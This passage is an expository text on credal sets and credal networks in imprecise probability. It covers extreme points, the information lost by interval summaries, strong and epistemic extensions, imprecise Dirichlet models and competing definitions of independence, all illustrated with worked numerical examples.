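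*Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (Škulj, 2022) gives the correct rule for extreme points, a rule that goes back to work from 1994. All outcomes but one have probabilities at an endpoint of their intervals, and the last outcome gets the remaining probability, which must fall within its own interval. If two outcomes had probabilities strictly inside their intervals, one could move a little probability from the first to the second, or the same amount in the opposite direction. The original mass function would be an equal mixture of the two results, so it would not be an extreme point.

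The corrected intervals from the end of the previous section were [0.2, 0.5] for A, [0.3, 0.4] for B and [0.2, 0.4] for C. They have four extreme points:

- (0.2, 0.4, 0.4)
- (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)
- (0.3, 0.3, 0.4)
- (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)

Only (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) consist entirely of endpoints. A program that combined endpoints would find these and miss the others, with no sign of an error. If A then turned out to be false, the program would put the probability of B between 0.50 and 0.60, when the correct range is 0.43 to 0.67. The mistake makes answers look more precise than they are. It does not affect Yang and colleagues' estimates for power lines, because their intervals come from the imprecise Dirichlet model.

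### What intervals leave out

According to the encyclopedia, a summary in intervals leaves out information, and it mentions Ellsberg's urn of red, blue and yellow marbles. The intervals for blue and yellow, both [0, 2/3], don't show that the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. But a reader can work that out here, because the probability of red is exactly 1/3 and all three must add up to 1.

Often the loss is permanent. Suppose two experts judge the state of another pump.

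| | Failed | Worn | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Interval | [0.2, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.5] | [0.2, 0.3] |

The experts disagree about failure, but both think the pump is more likely to be worn than sound. The convex hull of their opinions is the line segment between two points, and everywhere on it the probability of "worn" exceeds that of "sound" by at least 0.1. The intervals also allow (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), where "worn" and "sound" are equally likely. In the drawing, the intervals enclose a parallelogram with the experts at opposite corners.

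Losing a gap of 0.1 matters more once evidence arrives. Suppose we learn that the pump has not failed. Expert 1's probability that it is worn becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.60, and Expert 2's becomes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so they almost agree. The intervals give a range of 0.50 to 0.71, because they also admit (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). An analyst who had kept only the intervals would therefore greatly overstate the uncertainty about this probability.

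With four or more outcomes, replacing a credal set with intervals can discard even basic facts. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines two tosses of a coin, each with an even chance of heads, that may depend on each other in any way. Someone might place the coin the second time so that it matches the first result, or so that it doesn't. With the outcomes ordered HH, HT, TH and TT, the credal set has the extreme points (½, 0, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½, 0). Each outcome has the interval [0, ½], but those intervals also admit (½, ½, 0, 0), in which the first toss is certain to land heads.

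An analyst can fix this by stating bounds for every event, including "heads on the first toss", and not only for single outcomes. Intervals on single outcomes can describe only some of the credal sets that bounds on events can (*Uncertainty measures*, 2021). In the coin example, the bounds on events determine the credal set exactly. Walley shows that bounds on events can also become inadequate after an observation. Suppose we learn that at least one toss landed heads. The updated extreme points are (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½) for HH, HT and TH, so HT and TH are equally likely in every member of the set. Bounds on events can't express this, because they also allow (½, ½, 0), which gives HT probability ½ and TH probability 0.

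### Judgements without numbers

People often find it easier to compare outcomes than to put numbers on them. In another of Walley's examples, a forecaster makes three judgements about a football match. The home team is no more likely to win than not to win. It is at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. For win, draw and loss, the credal set that satisfies all three has these extreme points:

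- (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- (1/2, 1/4, 1/4)
- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The probability therefore ranges from 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, from 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and from 0 to 1/3 for a loss. If the forecaster reports only these intervals, the credal set grows and gains two extreme points. At one of them, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), a draw is more likely than a win, and at the other, (5/12, 1/4, 1/3), a loss is more likely than a draw, so each contradicts something the forecaster said.

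This changes the forecaster's attitude to bets. A bet that gains £1 if the home team wins and loses £1 if it draws has a lower expectation of zero under the original judgements, so the forecaster does not expect to lose by it. Under the intervals, its lower expectation is a loss of about 17p. If the forecaster learns that the home team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the judgements and 2/5 under the intervals.

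Miranda and Destercke, in *Extreme Points of the Credal Sets Generated by Comparative Probabilities*, explain the problem geometrically. A limit on the probability of one outcome is a line parallel to a side of the triangle. The boundary of "a win is at least as likely as a draw" runs from the "loss" corner to the middle of the opposite side, so lines parallel to the sides can't reproduce it. Their results imply that, for three or more outcomes, intervals never exactly capture a set of comparisons between single outcomes, except in the trivial cases where there are no comparisons or the comparisons make every outcome equally likely.

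Comparisons can lose information too. Miranda and Destercke consider two experts, one who ranks three outcomes by probability as A, B, C and one who ranks them as C, B, A. The experts share no comparisons, so a credal set defined only by shared comparisons would be vacuous. But both put B in the middle, so neither can give it a probability above one half. The convex hull of the two experts' credal sets keeps that limit, as does the interval for B.

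A credal set can also combine comparisons between probabilities with bounds on them. In an example that Cozman and Mauá draw in the triangle, the first outcome is at least as likely as the third and at least half as likely as the second. The first outcome's probability is at most 2/3, and the third's lies in [1/6, 1/3]. These constraints form a pentagon, and one of its extreme points is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), where the boundaries of the two comparisons cross.

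Levi lists comparisons, upper and lower probabilities, and sets of probability functions as different ways philosophers represent a person's state of judgement. The football example is a good reason to choose sets. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga argues in terms of intervals but concedes in a footnote that the set-based framework is superior.

### Expectations describe the whole set

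Each of these judgements limits the expectation of some bet. The lower probability of a win is the lower expectation of a ticket that pays £1 for a win and nothing otherwise. Judging a win at least as likely as a draw means that the bet on a win against a draw has a lower expectation of at least zero. Walley notes that closed convex credal sets correspond one to one with consistent lists of lower expectations that cover every possible bet.

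In the triangle, each lower expectation gives a straight line that touches the edge of the credal set, and the payoffs of the bet determine the line's slope. Intervals give lines in only three directions. Lines in all directions determine the outline of any closed convex set exactly, because such a set has no dents that the lines would pass over.

Adding mixtures to a set doesn't change the lower expectation of a bet, because the minimum always occurs at an extreme point. The two experts' judgments about the pump therefore give the same bounds whether or not the credal set includes mixtures that neither expert holds, such as (0.35, 0.4, 0.25). This is a good practical reason to work with the convex hull, at least when only expectations are needed.

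A closed set includes its boundary, so it can't distinguish "a win is more likely than a draw" from "a win is at least as likely as a draw". Miranda and Destercke point out that both statements lead to the same lower expectations, and suggest a richer model for anyone who needs to tell them apart.

### Dropping a variable

A credal set may cover several variables when an analyst needs only one of them. To marginalise a single joint mass function, the analyst sums the probabilities over all values of the unwanted variables. For a credal set, the analyst does this to every member, and if the original set is convex, so is the result. In practice, the analyst can marginalise just the extreme points and take the convex hull of the results.

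Marginalising can remove all the uncertainty in a joint credal set, as Walley's two tosses show. Both extreme points give heads on the first toss a probability of ½, so the marginal credal set for that toss contains a single mass function. The uncertainty was only about how the tosses were linked. An analyst who first reduced the joint set to intervals, [0, ½] for each of the four outcomes, and then marginalised would get [0, 1] for heads on the first toss.

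The same thing happens on a smaller scale when someone merges two outcomes of one variable. Suppose the engineer wants the probability that the next pump is failed or worn. The extreme points in the table give 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the interval is [0.4, 0.6]. Adding the separate bounds for "failed" and "worn" gives [0.4, 0.8], which is twice as wide.

### Constraints or extreme points

*Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) describes two ways for a computer to store a credal set, as a list of linear inequalities or as a list of extreme points. Standard algorithms convert one into the other, but the resulting list can be enormous. Mauá and Cozman call the two forms mathematically equivalent "but not computationally interchangeable", because some algorithms for credal networks need inequalities as input and others need extreme points.

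*Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) gives an example with twenty outcomes, each of which effectively has the probability interval [0, 0.1]. Each extreme point assigns 0.1 to ten outcomes and zero to the other ten, so there are 184,756 extreme points. Listing them all takes several million numbers, whereas the intervals can be described with forty.

Other intervals on twenty outcomes have ten times as many extreme points. By Škulj's rule, any of the n outcomes can take the remainder, and each of the others is at its lower or upper bound. The number of ways to divide the others between the two bounds is greatest when the split is as even as possible. For ten outcomes this gives a maximum of 10 × 126 = 1,260, which Škulj reaches with the interval [1/11, 1/9] for every outcome. Reducing each lower bound to 1/20 enlarges the credal set but leaves it with only 90 extreme points, so the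 number of extreme points does not indicate how imprecise the set is.

The maximum depends heavily on what kind of information defines the set. Miranda and Destercke give 2ⁿ⁻¹ for comparisons between single outcomes and cite n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) for bounds on every event.

| Source of the credal set | 3 outcomes | 10 outcomes | 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and the imprecise Dirichlet model | 3 | 10 | 20 |
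| Comparisons between single outcomes | 4 | 512 | 524,288 |
| Intervals on single outcomes | 6 | 1,260 | 1,847,560 |
| Bounds on every event | 6 | 3,628,800 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Converting extreme points to inequalities can lengthen the description just as much. For example, there are 40 ways to change an even split over 21 outcomes by moving a small fixed amount of probability from the last outcome to one of the others, or from one of the others to the last. The credal set with the resulting 40 mass functions as its extreme points needs 2²⁰ inequalities, more than a million.

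One response is to keep only some of the extreme points. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) does this for a type of model that builds a joint distribution from layers of weighted sums and products, with intervals for the weights. In an example with three weights, it keeps three of the six extreme points. The paper argues that neighbouring extreme points often differ too little to affect the results much, and that with a hundred weights there could be as many as 100! of them. (For intervals the maximum is really about 5 × 10³⁰, a far smaller number but still far too many to list.)

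Dropping extreme points shrinks the credal set in a way that can be hard to detect. In the earlier example with intervals [0.2, 0.5] for A, B and C, if we keep only (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), each outcome still ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, so checking the intervals does not reveal the change. But the upper probability of A given that C is false falls from 0.71 to 0.63.

Computing a single lower expectation does not require listing the extreme points. With intervals, one can start every outcome at its lower bound and then hand out the remaining probability in order of value, lowest first, filling each outcome to its upper bound before moving to the next. In Škulj's example, four outcomes with values 4, 1, 3 and 2 each have the interval [1/5, 1/3]. The lower bounds use up 4/5, leaving 1/5. The outcome with value 1 takes 2/15, which fills it, and the outcome with value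 2 takes the last 1/15. This gives the extreme point with the lowest expectation, 34/15 or about 2.27, without computing the other eleven. For other linear constraints, such as the football judgements, linear programming can find the lower expectation.

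## Third level: a set of joint distributions for the network

One gets a joint distribution from a Bayesian network by multiplying exact table entries. When each row of the tables holds a credal set instead, one must first choose a distribution from each set, and different choices lead to different joint distributions.

In *Bayesian Networks with Imprecise Probabilities*, Corani, Antonucci and Zaffalon (2012) use a network small enough for the reader to follow the whole construction. A parent X0 has two children, X1 and X2, with no arrow between them. All three variables are true-or-false, and small letters again mean "true".

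- P(x0) lies in [0.2, 0.5]
- P(x1 | x0) lies in [0.3, 0.4] and P(x1 | not x0) in [0.1, 0.2]
- P(x2 | x0) lies in [0.5, 0.6] and P(x2 | not x0) in [0.7, 0.8]

### Building the strong extension

Each of the five intervals describes the credal set for one row. We pick one mass function from each set and multiply them with the usual product formula. If we take the lower ends of the intervals for P(x0), P(x1 | x0) and P(x2 | x0), the combination x0, x1, x2 has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. The upper ends give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Since the choice in one row doesn't restrict the choice in another, both values are possible, and the interval for this combination is [0.03, 0.12].

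Mauá and Cozman use the term "complete extension" for the set of all joint distributions that one can build this way. Each is the joint distribution of an ordinary Bayesian network on the graph. The strong extension is the convex hull of the complete extension, so it also contains every mixture of these distributions.

There are infinitely many products, but 32 of them determine the whole set. If the other four rows stay fixed, every joint probability changes at a constant rate as P(x0) changes. The joint distribution for P(x0) = 0.35, halfway between 0.2 and 0.5, is therefore an even mixture of those for 0.2 and 0.5. The same argument works for the other rows, so every product is a mixture of products that use only the ends of the intervals. Each of the five rows has two ends, which gives 2⁵ = 32 such products.

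All 32 are necessary. Mauá and Cozman prove that multiplying one extreme point from every local credal set always gives an extreme point of the joint set. In this network, for example, a mixture can have P(x0) = 0.2 only if every distribution in it does, because none has a lower value. The same then applies to the other four rows, so the distributions in the mixture must all be identical.

The number of extreme points grows quickly with the number of rows. The Yugoslavia network had eighteen rows, so with an interval in each it would have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 extreme points. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (Da Rocha and Cozman, 2013) gives an example with only four variables, three of them parents of the fourth. Each variable has three values, so there are 30 rows. With three extreme points per row, there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 206 trillion.

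Recording only an interval for each complete combination of values would be much shorter, but it loses information, just as it did for a single variable. In the X0 network, the intervals for the eight combinations limit P(x0) only to [0.16, 0.60], while the original table limits it to [0.2, 0.5].

### Mixtures that break the graph's independences

Rocchi and colleagues define the strong extension as a convex hull and then write that each distribution in it factorises, meaning it obeys the product formula for the graph. Antonucci and Zaffalon (2008), in *Decision-theoretic specification of credal networks*, write more loosely that credal networks can be regarded as sets of Bayesian networks. Both descriptions are correct for the complete extension but not, in general, for the convex hull.

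Suppose two variables, A and B, have no arrow between them, and P(a) and P(b) each lie in [0.2, 0.8]. The product P(a, b) is 0.04 if both are 0.2, and 0.64 if both are 0.8. An even mixture of these two joint distributions belongs to the strong extension. In the mixture, P(a) and P(b) are both 0.5, but P(a, b) is 0.34 instead of the 0.25 that independence would require. Learning that A is true therefore raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.68.

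We can see where the dependence comes from if A and B are the breakdowns of two machines. One expert gives each machine a 20 per cent chance of breaking down, another gives each 80 per cent, and both consider the breakdowns independent. Someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right has the mixed distribution. If the first machine breaks down, the expert who said 80 per cent is probably right, so the second machine is more likely to break down.

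When the intervals are narrow, a mixture can violate independence only slightly. For two unconnected variables, P(a, b) in a mixture can differ from P(a) × P(b) by at most a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. For the machines, that is 0.6 × 0.6 / 4 = 0.09. In the X0 network, X1 and X2 should be independent once X0 is known, and their intervals given x0 are each 0.1 wide, so the discrepancy is at most 0.0025. In the earlier network of H, G and Q, an arrow joins every pair of variables, so the graph implies no independence that a mixture could violate.

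Cozman (2013), in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, notes that a convex set can contain members that don't factorise even when all its extreme points do, and explains why people disagree about admitting them. On the betting interpretation, two people with the same lower and upper expectations behave identically, so insisting on a difference between a set and its convex hull is excessive. But if an exact distribution exists and the modeller is sure that A and B are independent in it, the mixture with 0.34 can't be the true distribution. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, keep only the products, an approach known as complete independence.

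The choice does not affect the bounds on any probability, including a conditional one. Mauá and Cozman show that one of the products always attains each bound. The choice does matter if the joint set is narrowed later. Suppose new data establish that P(a) and P(b) are both exactly 0.5. Putting these values in the tables and multiplying gives P(a, b) = 0.25. An analyst who instead searches the old strong extension for members with those two probabilities will find values of P(a, b) from 0.16 to 0.34. An analyst with new information about a table should therefore update the table and then rebuild the joint set.

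The case for including the mixtures is that they commit the modeller to as little as possible. Cozman proves that, when the local credal sets are convex, the strong extension is the largest joint credal set that agrees with the tables and whose extreme points all satisfy the Markov condition. (Other definitions of independence lead to other joint sets.)

### Rows that belong together

In the X0 network, a modeller who picks 0.3 for P(x1 | x0) can still pick any value from 0.1 to 0.2 for P(x1 | not x0). A network with this freedom in every row is called separately specified. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) defends this as a natural way to express imprecision and adds that ties between rows cause difficulties with conditional independence.

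A single variable can instead have an extensive specification, which lists whole tables rather than separate rows. Suppose two experts fill in the table for X1.

| | P(x1 given x0) | P(x1 given not x0) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expert 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The experts' answers, taken row by row, span the intervals [0.3, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.2], as before. A separate specification therefore also admits a table with 0.3 and 0.1 and another with 0.4 and 0.2, neither of which any expert proposed. These extra tables widen the interval for the probability of x1. With P(x0) in [0.2, 0.5], the experts' own tables give [0.16, 0.25], while combining rows freely gives [0.14, 0.30].

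Free combination doesn't always widen the answer. If one expert had proposed 0.3 and 0.1 and the other 0.4 and 0.2, both methods would have given [0.14, 0.30], because one table would have contained the lowest value in both rows and the other the highest. An analyst can't tell whether a tie between rows matters without looking at the question.

Da Rocha and Cozman warn that the joint set formed from an extensive specification can contain unexpected members. Their example is abstract, but the two experts show the same effect. In any mixture of the experts' tables, the two entries add up to 0.5. This can change when we mix joint distributions instead. Suppose we evenly mix one that has P(x0) = 0.2 and Expert 1's table with one that has P(x0) = 0.5 and Expert 2's table. Most of the probability of x0 comes from the second distribution and most of the probability of "not x0" from the first, so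 the mixture's row for x0 is closer to Expert 2's and its row for "not x0" is closer to Expert 1's. Its entries are 0.37 and 0.16, which add up to 0.53, so the convex hull includes a distribution that violates the constraint the extensive specification was supposed to preserve.

A modeller may also want a tie between rows to express a judgement about how they compare. Mauá and Cozman mention qualitative probabilistic networks, in which people state inequalities between probabilities instead of numbers. One such inequality, positive additive synergy, could apply to the invasion of Yugoslavia, whose parents are an attack and a military build-up. It requires an attack to raise the probability of invasion at least as much with a build-up as without one. Separate limits on each row can't express this because it compares all four rows of the table.

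### A missing entry in the data

Ties can also run between the tables of different variables. Antonucci and Zaffalon argue that some problems can be modelled only by networks that are not separately specified, and incomplete data can easily create one. Suppose an engineer has records of five machines that show whether each one overheated (A) and whether it failed (B). In the graph, A is the parent of B. Four of the records are complete:

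- one machine overheated and failed
- one overheated and did not fail
- two did neither

The fifth machine failed, but nobody noted whether it had overheated, so there are two possible data sets. The engineer can fill in the tables with the observed frequencies from each.

| Missing entry | P(a) | P(b given a) | P(b given not a) | P(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overheated | 3/5 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/5 |
| did not overheat | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/5 |

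P(b) is 2/5 in both cases because the engineer knows that exactly two of the five machines failed. But a separately specified network would use the intervals [2/5, 3/5], [1/2, 2/3] and [0, 1/3], and combine their endpoints in all eight ways. Taking 2/5 for P(a), 1/2 for P(b | a) and 0 for P(b | not a) gives P(b) = 0.20, and taking the upper endpoint of every interval gives 0.53. The network's interval for P(b) would therefore be [0.20, 0.53], although the frequency is known from the records to be exactly 0.40.

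Neither of these combinations matches a possible data set. P(a) = 2/5 requires that the fifth machine did not overheat, while P(b | not a) = 0 requires that it did.

### Encoding a tie with an extra node

Adding a parent can restore the tie. The engineer adds a node D for the missing entry, with the values "overheated" and "did not overheat", and draws arrows from D to both A and B. Given a value of D, every probability in the tables for A and B is exact, because D selects one line of the table above. Only the probabilities for D remain imprecise. If the engineer knows nothing about why the entry is missing, D gets a vacuous credal set.

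The enlarged network is separately specified because D has only one row and every other row holds a single mass function. Its strong extension has two extreme points, one for each possible data set. P(b) is 2/5 in both, so the false interval disappears.

Da Rocha and Cozman describe an earlier version of this method, by Cano, Cano and Moral, and call the added nodes "transparent" variables. In that version each added node belongs to one table and has one value for each extreme point, so the node for X1 would have one value per expert. If the rows of a table can vary separately, each row gets its own added node. Antonucci and Zaffalon extended the idea to ties between tables, so algorithms that can handle only separately specified networks also work for tied ones.

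This representation can be very large. With twenty missing true-or-false entries, there are up to 2²⁰ possible data sets, more than a million, and a single node for all of them would need a value for each. Converting in the other direction, from separate rows to a list of whole tables, can cause the same problem. In da Rocha and Cozman's four-variable example, the child has 27 rows with three extreme points each, which requires storing 81 mass functions row by row, or 3²⁷ whole tables, about 7.6 trillion.

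### One set of priors or one for each row

Complete data can also create ties if the analyst uses the imprecise Dirichlet model. In a network, the analyst has to decide what the model's total weight s covers. In the local version, each row of each table gets a separate model with its own weight s. The global version uses one set of priors over the complete combinations of values, and all the rows share a single weight s.

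Slides by de Campos for a 2010 summer school of SIPTA, the Society for Imprecise Probabilities, illustrate the two versions with marbles from two bags. In five draws, bag 1 produced two blue marbles and one red, and bag 2 produced two red. With s = 1, the local version gives these intervals:

- P(blue | bag 1) lies in [0.50, 0.75]
- P(blue | bag 2) lies in [0, 0.33]

The global version gives the same two intervals, but their upper ends can't occur together. If s is one unseen marble, as before, then P(blue | bag 1) reaches 0.75 only if that marble is blue and came from bag 1. Bag 2 then has no unseen marble, so its estimate is 0. If the marble is blue and its weight is split equally between the two bags, the estimates are 0.71 and 0.20.

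The local version gives [0.25, 0.61] for the probability that the next marble is blue, whichever bag it comes from, and the global version gives [0.33, 0.50]. The imprecise Dirichlet model would produce the second interval from the colours alone, with two blue marbles in five draws. With the local version, recording which bag each marble came from makes the interval for blue more than twice as wide.

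*Credal Nets with Probabilities Estimated with an Extreme Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Cano, Gómez-Olmedo and Moral, 2007) reports that researchers began with the local version and soon found that its intervals could be too wide to be useful. A little imprecision in every row can make a probability that depends on many rows very imprecise. The global version avoids much of this but is hard to compute with. Its ties could go into an extra node, but that node would need infinitely many values, one for every way of dividing up the weight. In 2007, Cano and colleagues knew of an algorithm for only one simple type of graph.

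Their proposal, the extreme imprecise Dirichlet model, admits only priors that put all their weight on one complete combination of values. There are finitely many such priors, so standard algorithms apply. They compare the extreme model with the global version on a variable X with two children, Y and Z, using a sample of two cases. Y and Z are true in both cases, while X is true in one and false in the other. With s = 2, they ask how high the probability of X can be when both children are true. The table also includes the local version and the lower bounds, which follow from the symmetry of the data.

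| Version | Probability that X is true, given that Y and Z are |
|---|---|
| Extreme | [0.25, 0.75] |
| Global | [0.20, 0.80] |
| Local | [0.04, 0.96] |

The global version reaches 0.80 by making all three variables true in one unseen case and all three false in the other. The extreme version can't do this because its two unseen cases must be identical. The local version allows two unseen cases in each of the five rows, or ten in all against two real ones, and they need not be consistent with one another. It reaches 0.96 by making X true in both unseen cases when estimating P(X), then assuming two more cases with X false when estimating how often the children are true when X is false.

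The extreme version's narrow interval may make it look better justified than it is. It excludes priors that divide their weight between two combinations, although these are no less reasonable than priors that don't. Cano and colleagues present the simpler calculation as its main advantage. In their example, excluding these priors often makes little difference, because the gap between the extreme and global versions is very small with three children and disappears with four or more.

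Rocchi and colleagues still use the local version as one of two ways to build their privacy-protecting networks, where excess width is less of a drawback. The global version is better for an analyst who wants to learn as much as possible from a small sample, wherever the calculation is feasible.

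## What independence means for sets of probabilities

A missing arrow in a Bayesian network means that two variables are independent, sometimes only when we know the values of certain others. Independence has two standard definitions. Under the first, X and Y are independent if learning Y leaves the probability of every value of X unchanged. Under the second, they are independent if every joint probability is a product, P(x) × P(y). The definitions are equivalent for a single distribution with no zero probabilities, so the modeller can use either.

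For a set of distributions, the choice between the two definitions of independence matters. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) treats them as separate starting points and adds that the product rule could apply either to each distribution or to the set as a whole. *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (2013) mentions a review that covers five types of independence. A missing arrow in a credal network therefore has no definite meaning until the modeller chooses a type of independence. Work on credal networks mostly uses four: complete independence, strong independence, epistemic irrelevance and epistemic independence.

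### Independence in each distribution

X and Y are completely independent if every distribution in their joint set obeys the product rule. *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) uses urns to show what evidence would justify each definition. One urn holds five red balls, two white ones and three that are red or white in unknown proportion, so the chance of drawing red is between 0.5 and 0.8. Another holds three red, three white and four unknown, so the chance is between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and neither draw affects the other. Each urn's contents fix an exact chance of drawing red from it, and the product rule holds whatever the contents are.

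*Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* gives another reason to impose the product rule. An expert may judge that two variables have zero mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about the other. Only distributions that obey the product rule have zero mutual information, so the judgement excludes all others.

Strong independence requires the product rule only at the extreme points of the joint set, so the set can be convex and include mixtures that break the rule, like the one in the previous section where P(a, b) was 0.34 instead of 0.25.

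Both definitions can be satisfied even when the variables are linked. Suppose we know that the twenty balls in the two urns are either all red or all white. The joint set has two extreme points, one for each case, and both obey the product rule. Yet the colour of a ball drawn from one urn tells us the colour of a ball drawn from the other. Couso and colleagues therefore reserve the name "strong independence" for sets that contain every combination of distributions from the two local credal sets. This also requires that we know of no link between the contents of the urns. A separately specified network always allows every combination.

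### Independence of the set as a whole

Y is epistemically irrelevant to X if learning the value of Y leaves the credal set for X unchanged. No distribution in the set has to satisfy the product rule P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y).

Couso and colleagues justify it with a third urn. The first ball comes from the first urn, as before. If it is red, the next ball comes from the second urn, and if it is white, from the third. The third urn also has three red, three white and four unknown balls, but its unknown balls may differ from those in the second. Whatever colour we see first, we know only that the next ball's chance of being red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The actual chance may still depend on the first colour, since it might be 0.7 in the second urn and 0.3 in the third.

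Irrelevance in one direction does not guarantee irrelevance in the other. Suppose we see only the second ball, and it is red. If the first urn has eight red balls, the second seven and the third three, the probability of drawing two reds is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the probability of drawing white then red is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The probability that the first ball was red is then 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. Other contents give probabilities as low as 0.30, so seeing the second ball widens the interval for the first from [0.5, 0.8] to [0.30, 0.90].

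Two variables are epistemically independent when each is epistemically irrelevant to the other. This concept suits someone who trusts the limits on each variable's probabilities, expects them to hold whatever value the other variable takes, and knows nothing about the mechanism behind either. De Bock, in *Reintroducing Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, describes epistemic irrelevance as a kind of "almost" stochastic independence, and recommends it where modellers assume exact independence only to make the mathematics easier.

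Couso, Moral and Walley disagree about cases where no known random mechanism produces the variables' values. Walley expects the epistemic concepts to be the most widely applicable there, because they have a simple meaning in terms of bets, namely that learning one outcome doesn't change which bets on the other are acceptable. Couso and Moral think strong independence is still appropriate if the physical processes that produce the two values are causally unrelated. All three concede that nobody has justified this use of strong independence in terms of bets.

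### Two tosses of a coin

An example from Walley's 1991 book shows how much the choice can matter. Someone tosses a coin twice, and the chance of heads on each toss is between 0.4 and 0.5. The problem is to find how likely the two results are to match.

Under strong independence, the set of joint distributions has four extreme points, one for each way of assigning 0.4 or 0.5 to the two tosses. Cozman lists two more that appear under epistemic independence.

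| Extreme point | HH | HT | TH | TT | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 0.5 and 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Product of 0.4 and 0.4 | 4/25 | 6/25 | 6/25 | 9/25 | 0.52 |
| Product of 0.4 and 0.5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0.50 |
| Product of 0.5 and 0.4 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 0.50 |
| Epistemic independence only | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Epistemic independence only | 2/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 5/11 |

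The probability of a match is therefore between 0.50 and 0.52 under strong independence, and between 5/11 and 5/9 (about 0.455 and 0.556) under epistemic independence. The second interval is about five times as wide.

The distribution (2/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/3) satisfies the epistemic conditions. The second toss lands heads with probability (2/9)/(4/9) = 0.5 if the first lands heads, and (2/9)/(5/9) = 0.4 if the first lands tails. Both values are within the limits, and the same holds with the tosses swapped because HT and TH are equally likely. But each toss lands heads with probability 4/9, so if the tosses were independent, HH would have probability 4/9 × 4/9, or about 0.198. Its actual probability is about 0.222, and the tosses are slightly more likely to match than independent tosses would be.

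In the distribution (2/11, 3/11, 3/11, 3/11) over HH, HT, TH and TT, the probability of heads on one toss is 0.4 if the other lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails. Each toss lands heads with probability 5/11, so the product rule would give HH a probability of about 0.207, but its actual probability is about 0.182. The tosses are slightly less likely to match than they would be under the product rule.

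We can also work out where the fractions come from. To make a match as likely as possible, let the second toss land heads with probability 0.5 after heads and 0.4 after tails. If p is the probability of heads on the first toss, the probability of a match is

0.5p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.1p

If we require only that the first toss be irrelevant to the second, p can be as low as 0.4, which makes the probability of a match 0.56. But then the probability of heads on the first toss, given tails on the second, is 0.20/0.56, or about 0.36. Epistemic independence rules this out because it is below the lower limit of 0.4. Raising p to 4/9 raises this conditional probability to exactly 0.4 and lowers the probability of a match to 5/9.

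Couso and colleagues ask the same question about their urns: how likely are the two balls to have the same colour?

| Assumption | Tosses match | Balls match |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| First epistemically irrelevant to second | [0.45, 0.56] | [0.30, 0.70] |
| Epistemic independence | [0.455, 0.556] | [0.32, 0.68] |
| Strong or complete independence | [0.50, 0.52] | [0.38, 0.62] |

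Even the weakest form of independence excludes a lot. Without it, the results might be certain to match or certain to differ.

All four definitions give the same bounds for some events. For example, the probability of two heads lies between 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under each of them. Couso and colleagues note that the bounds agree for any event that puts a separate condition on each variable. "The tosses match" is not such an event, because it compares the two tosses.

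### The epistemic extension of a network

The Markov condition makes each variable independent of its non-descendants other than its parents, once we know the parents' values. Reading "independent" as complete independence gives the complete extension from the previous section, and reading it as strong independence gives the strong extension. The epistemic extension is the largest set of joint distributions for which each variable's non-parent non-descendants are epistemically irrelevant to it given its parents, and every conditional probability is consistent with the tables.

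Write ndᵢ for the values of all the non-descendants of the i-th variable, including its parents, and K(Xᵢ | πᵢ) for the credal set in the row for the parents' values πᵢ. Leaving aside zero probabilities, a joint distribution belongs to the complete extension if, for every variable,

P(Xᵢ | ndᵢ) = P(Xᵢ | πᵢ), and this mass function is in K(Xᵢ | πᵢ)

It belongs to the epistemic extension if

P(Xᵢ | ndᵢ) is in K(Xᵢ | πᵢ)

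The only difference between the two extensions is that the complete extension applies one mass function from each row's credal set in every situation with that row's parent values, while the epistemic extension can apply a different one from the same set in each situation.

Suppose that, in the Yugoslavia network, the probability of an attack given a Soviet decision to invade lies between 0.6 and 0.8. In the complete extension, it has the same value in that range with or without a propaganda campaign. In the epistemic extension, it could be 0.75 with propaganda and 0.65 without, as long as the table for propaganda allows it. According to the first section, a modeller who thinks propaganda could provoke an attack must add an arrow. Under epistemic irrelevance, though, the existing graph already allows a weak effect of this kind.

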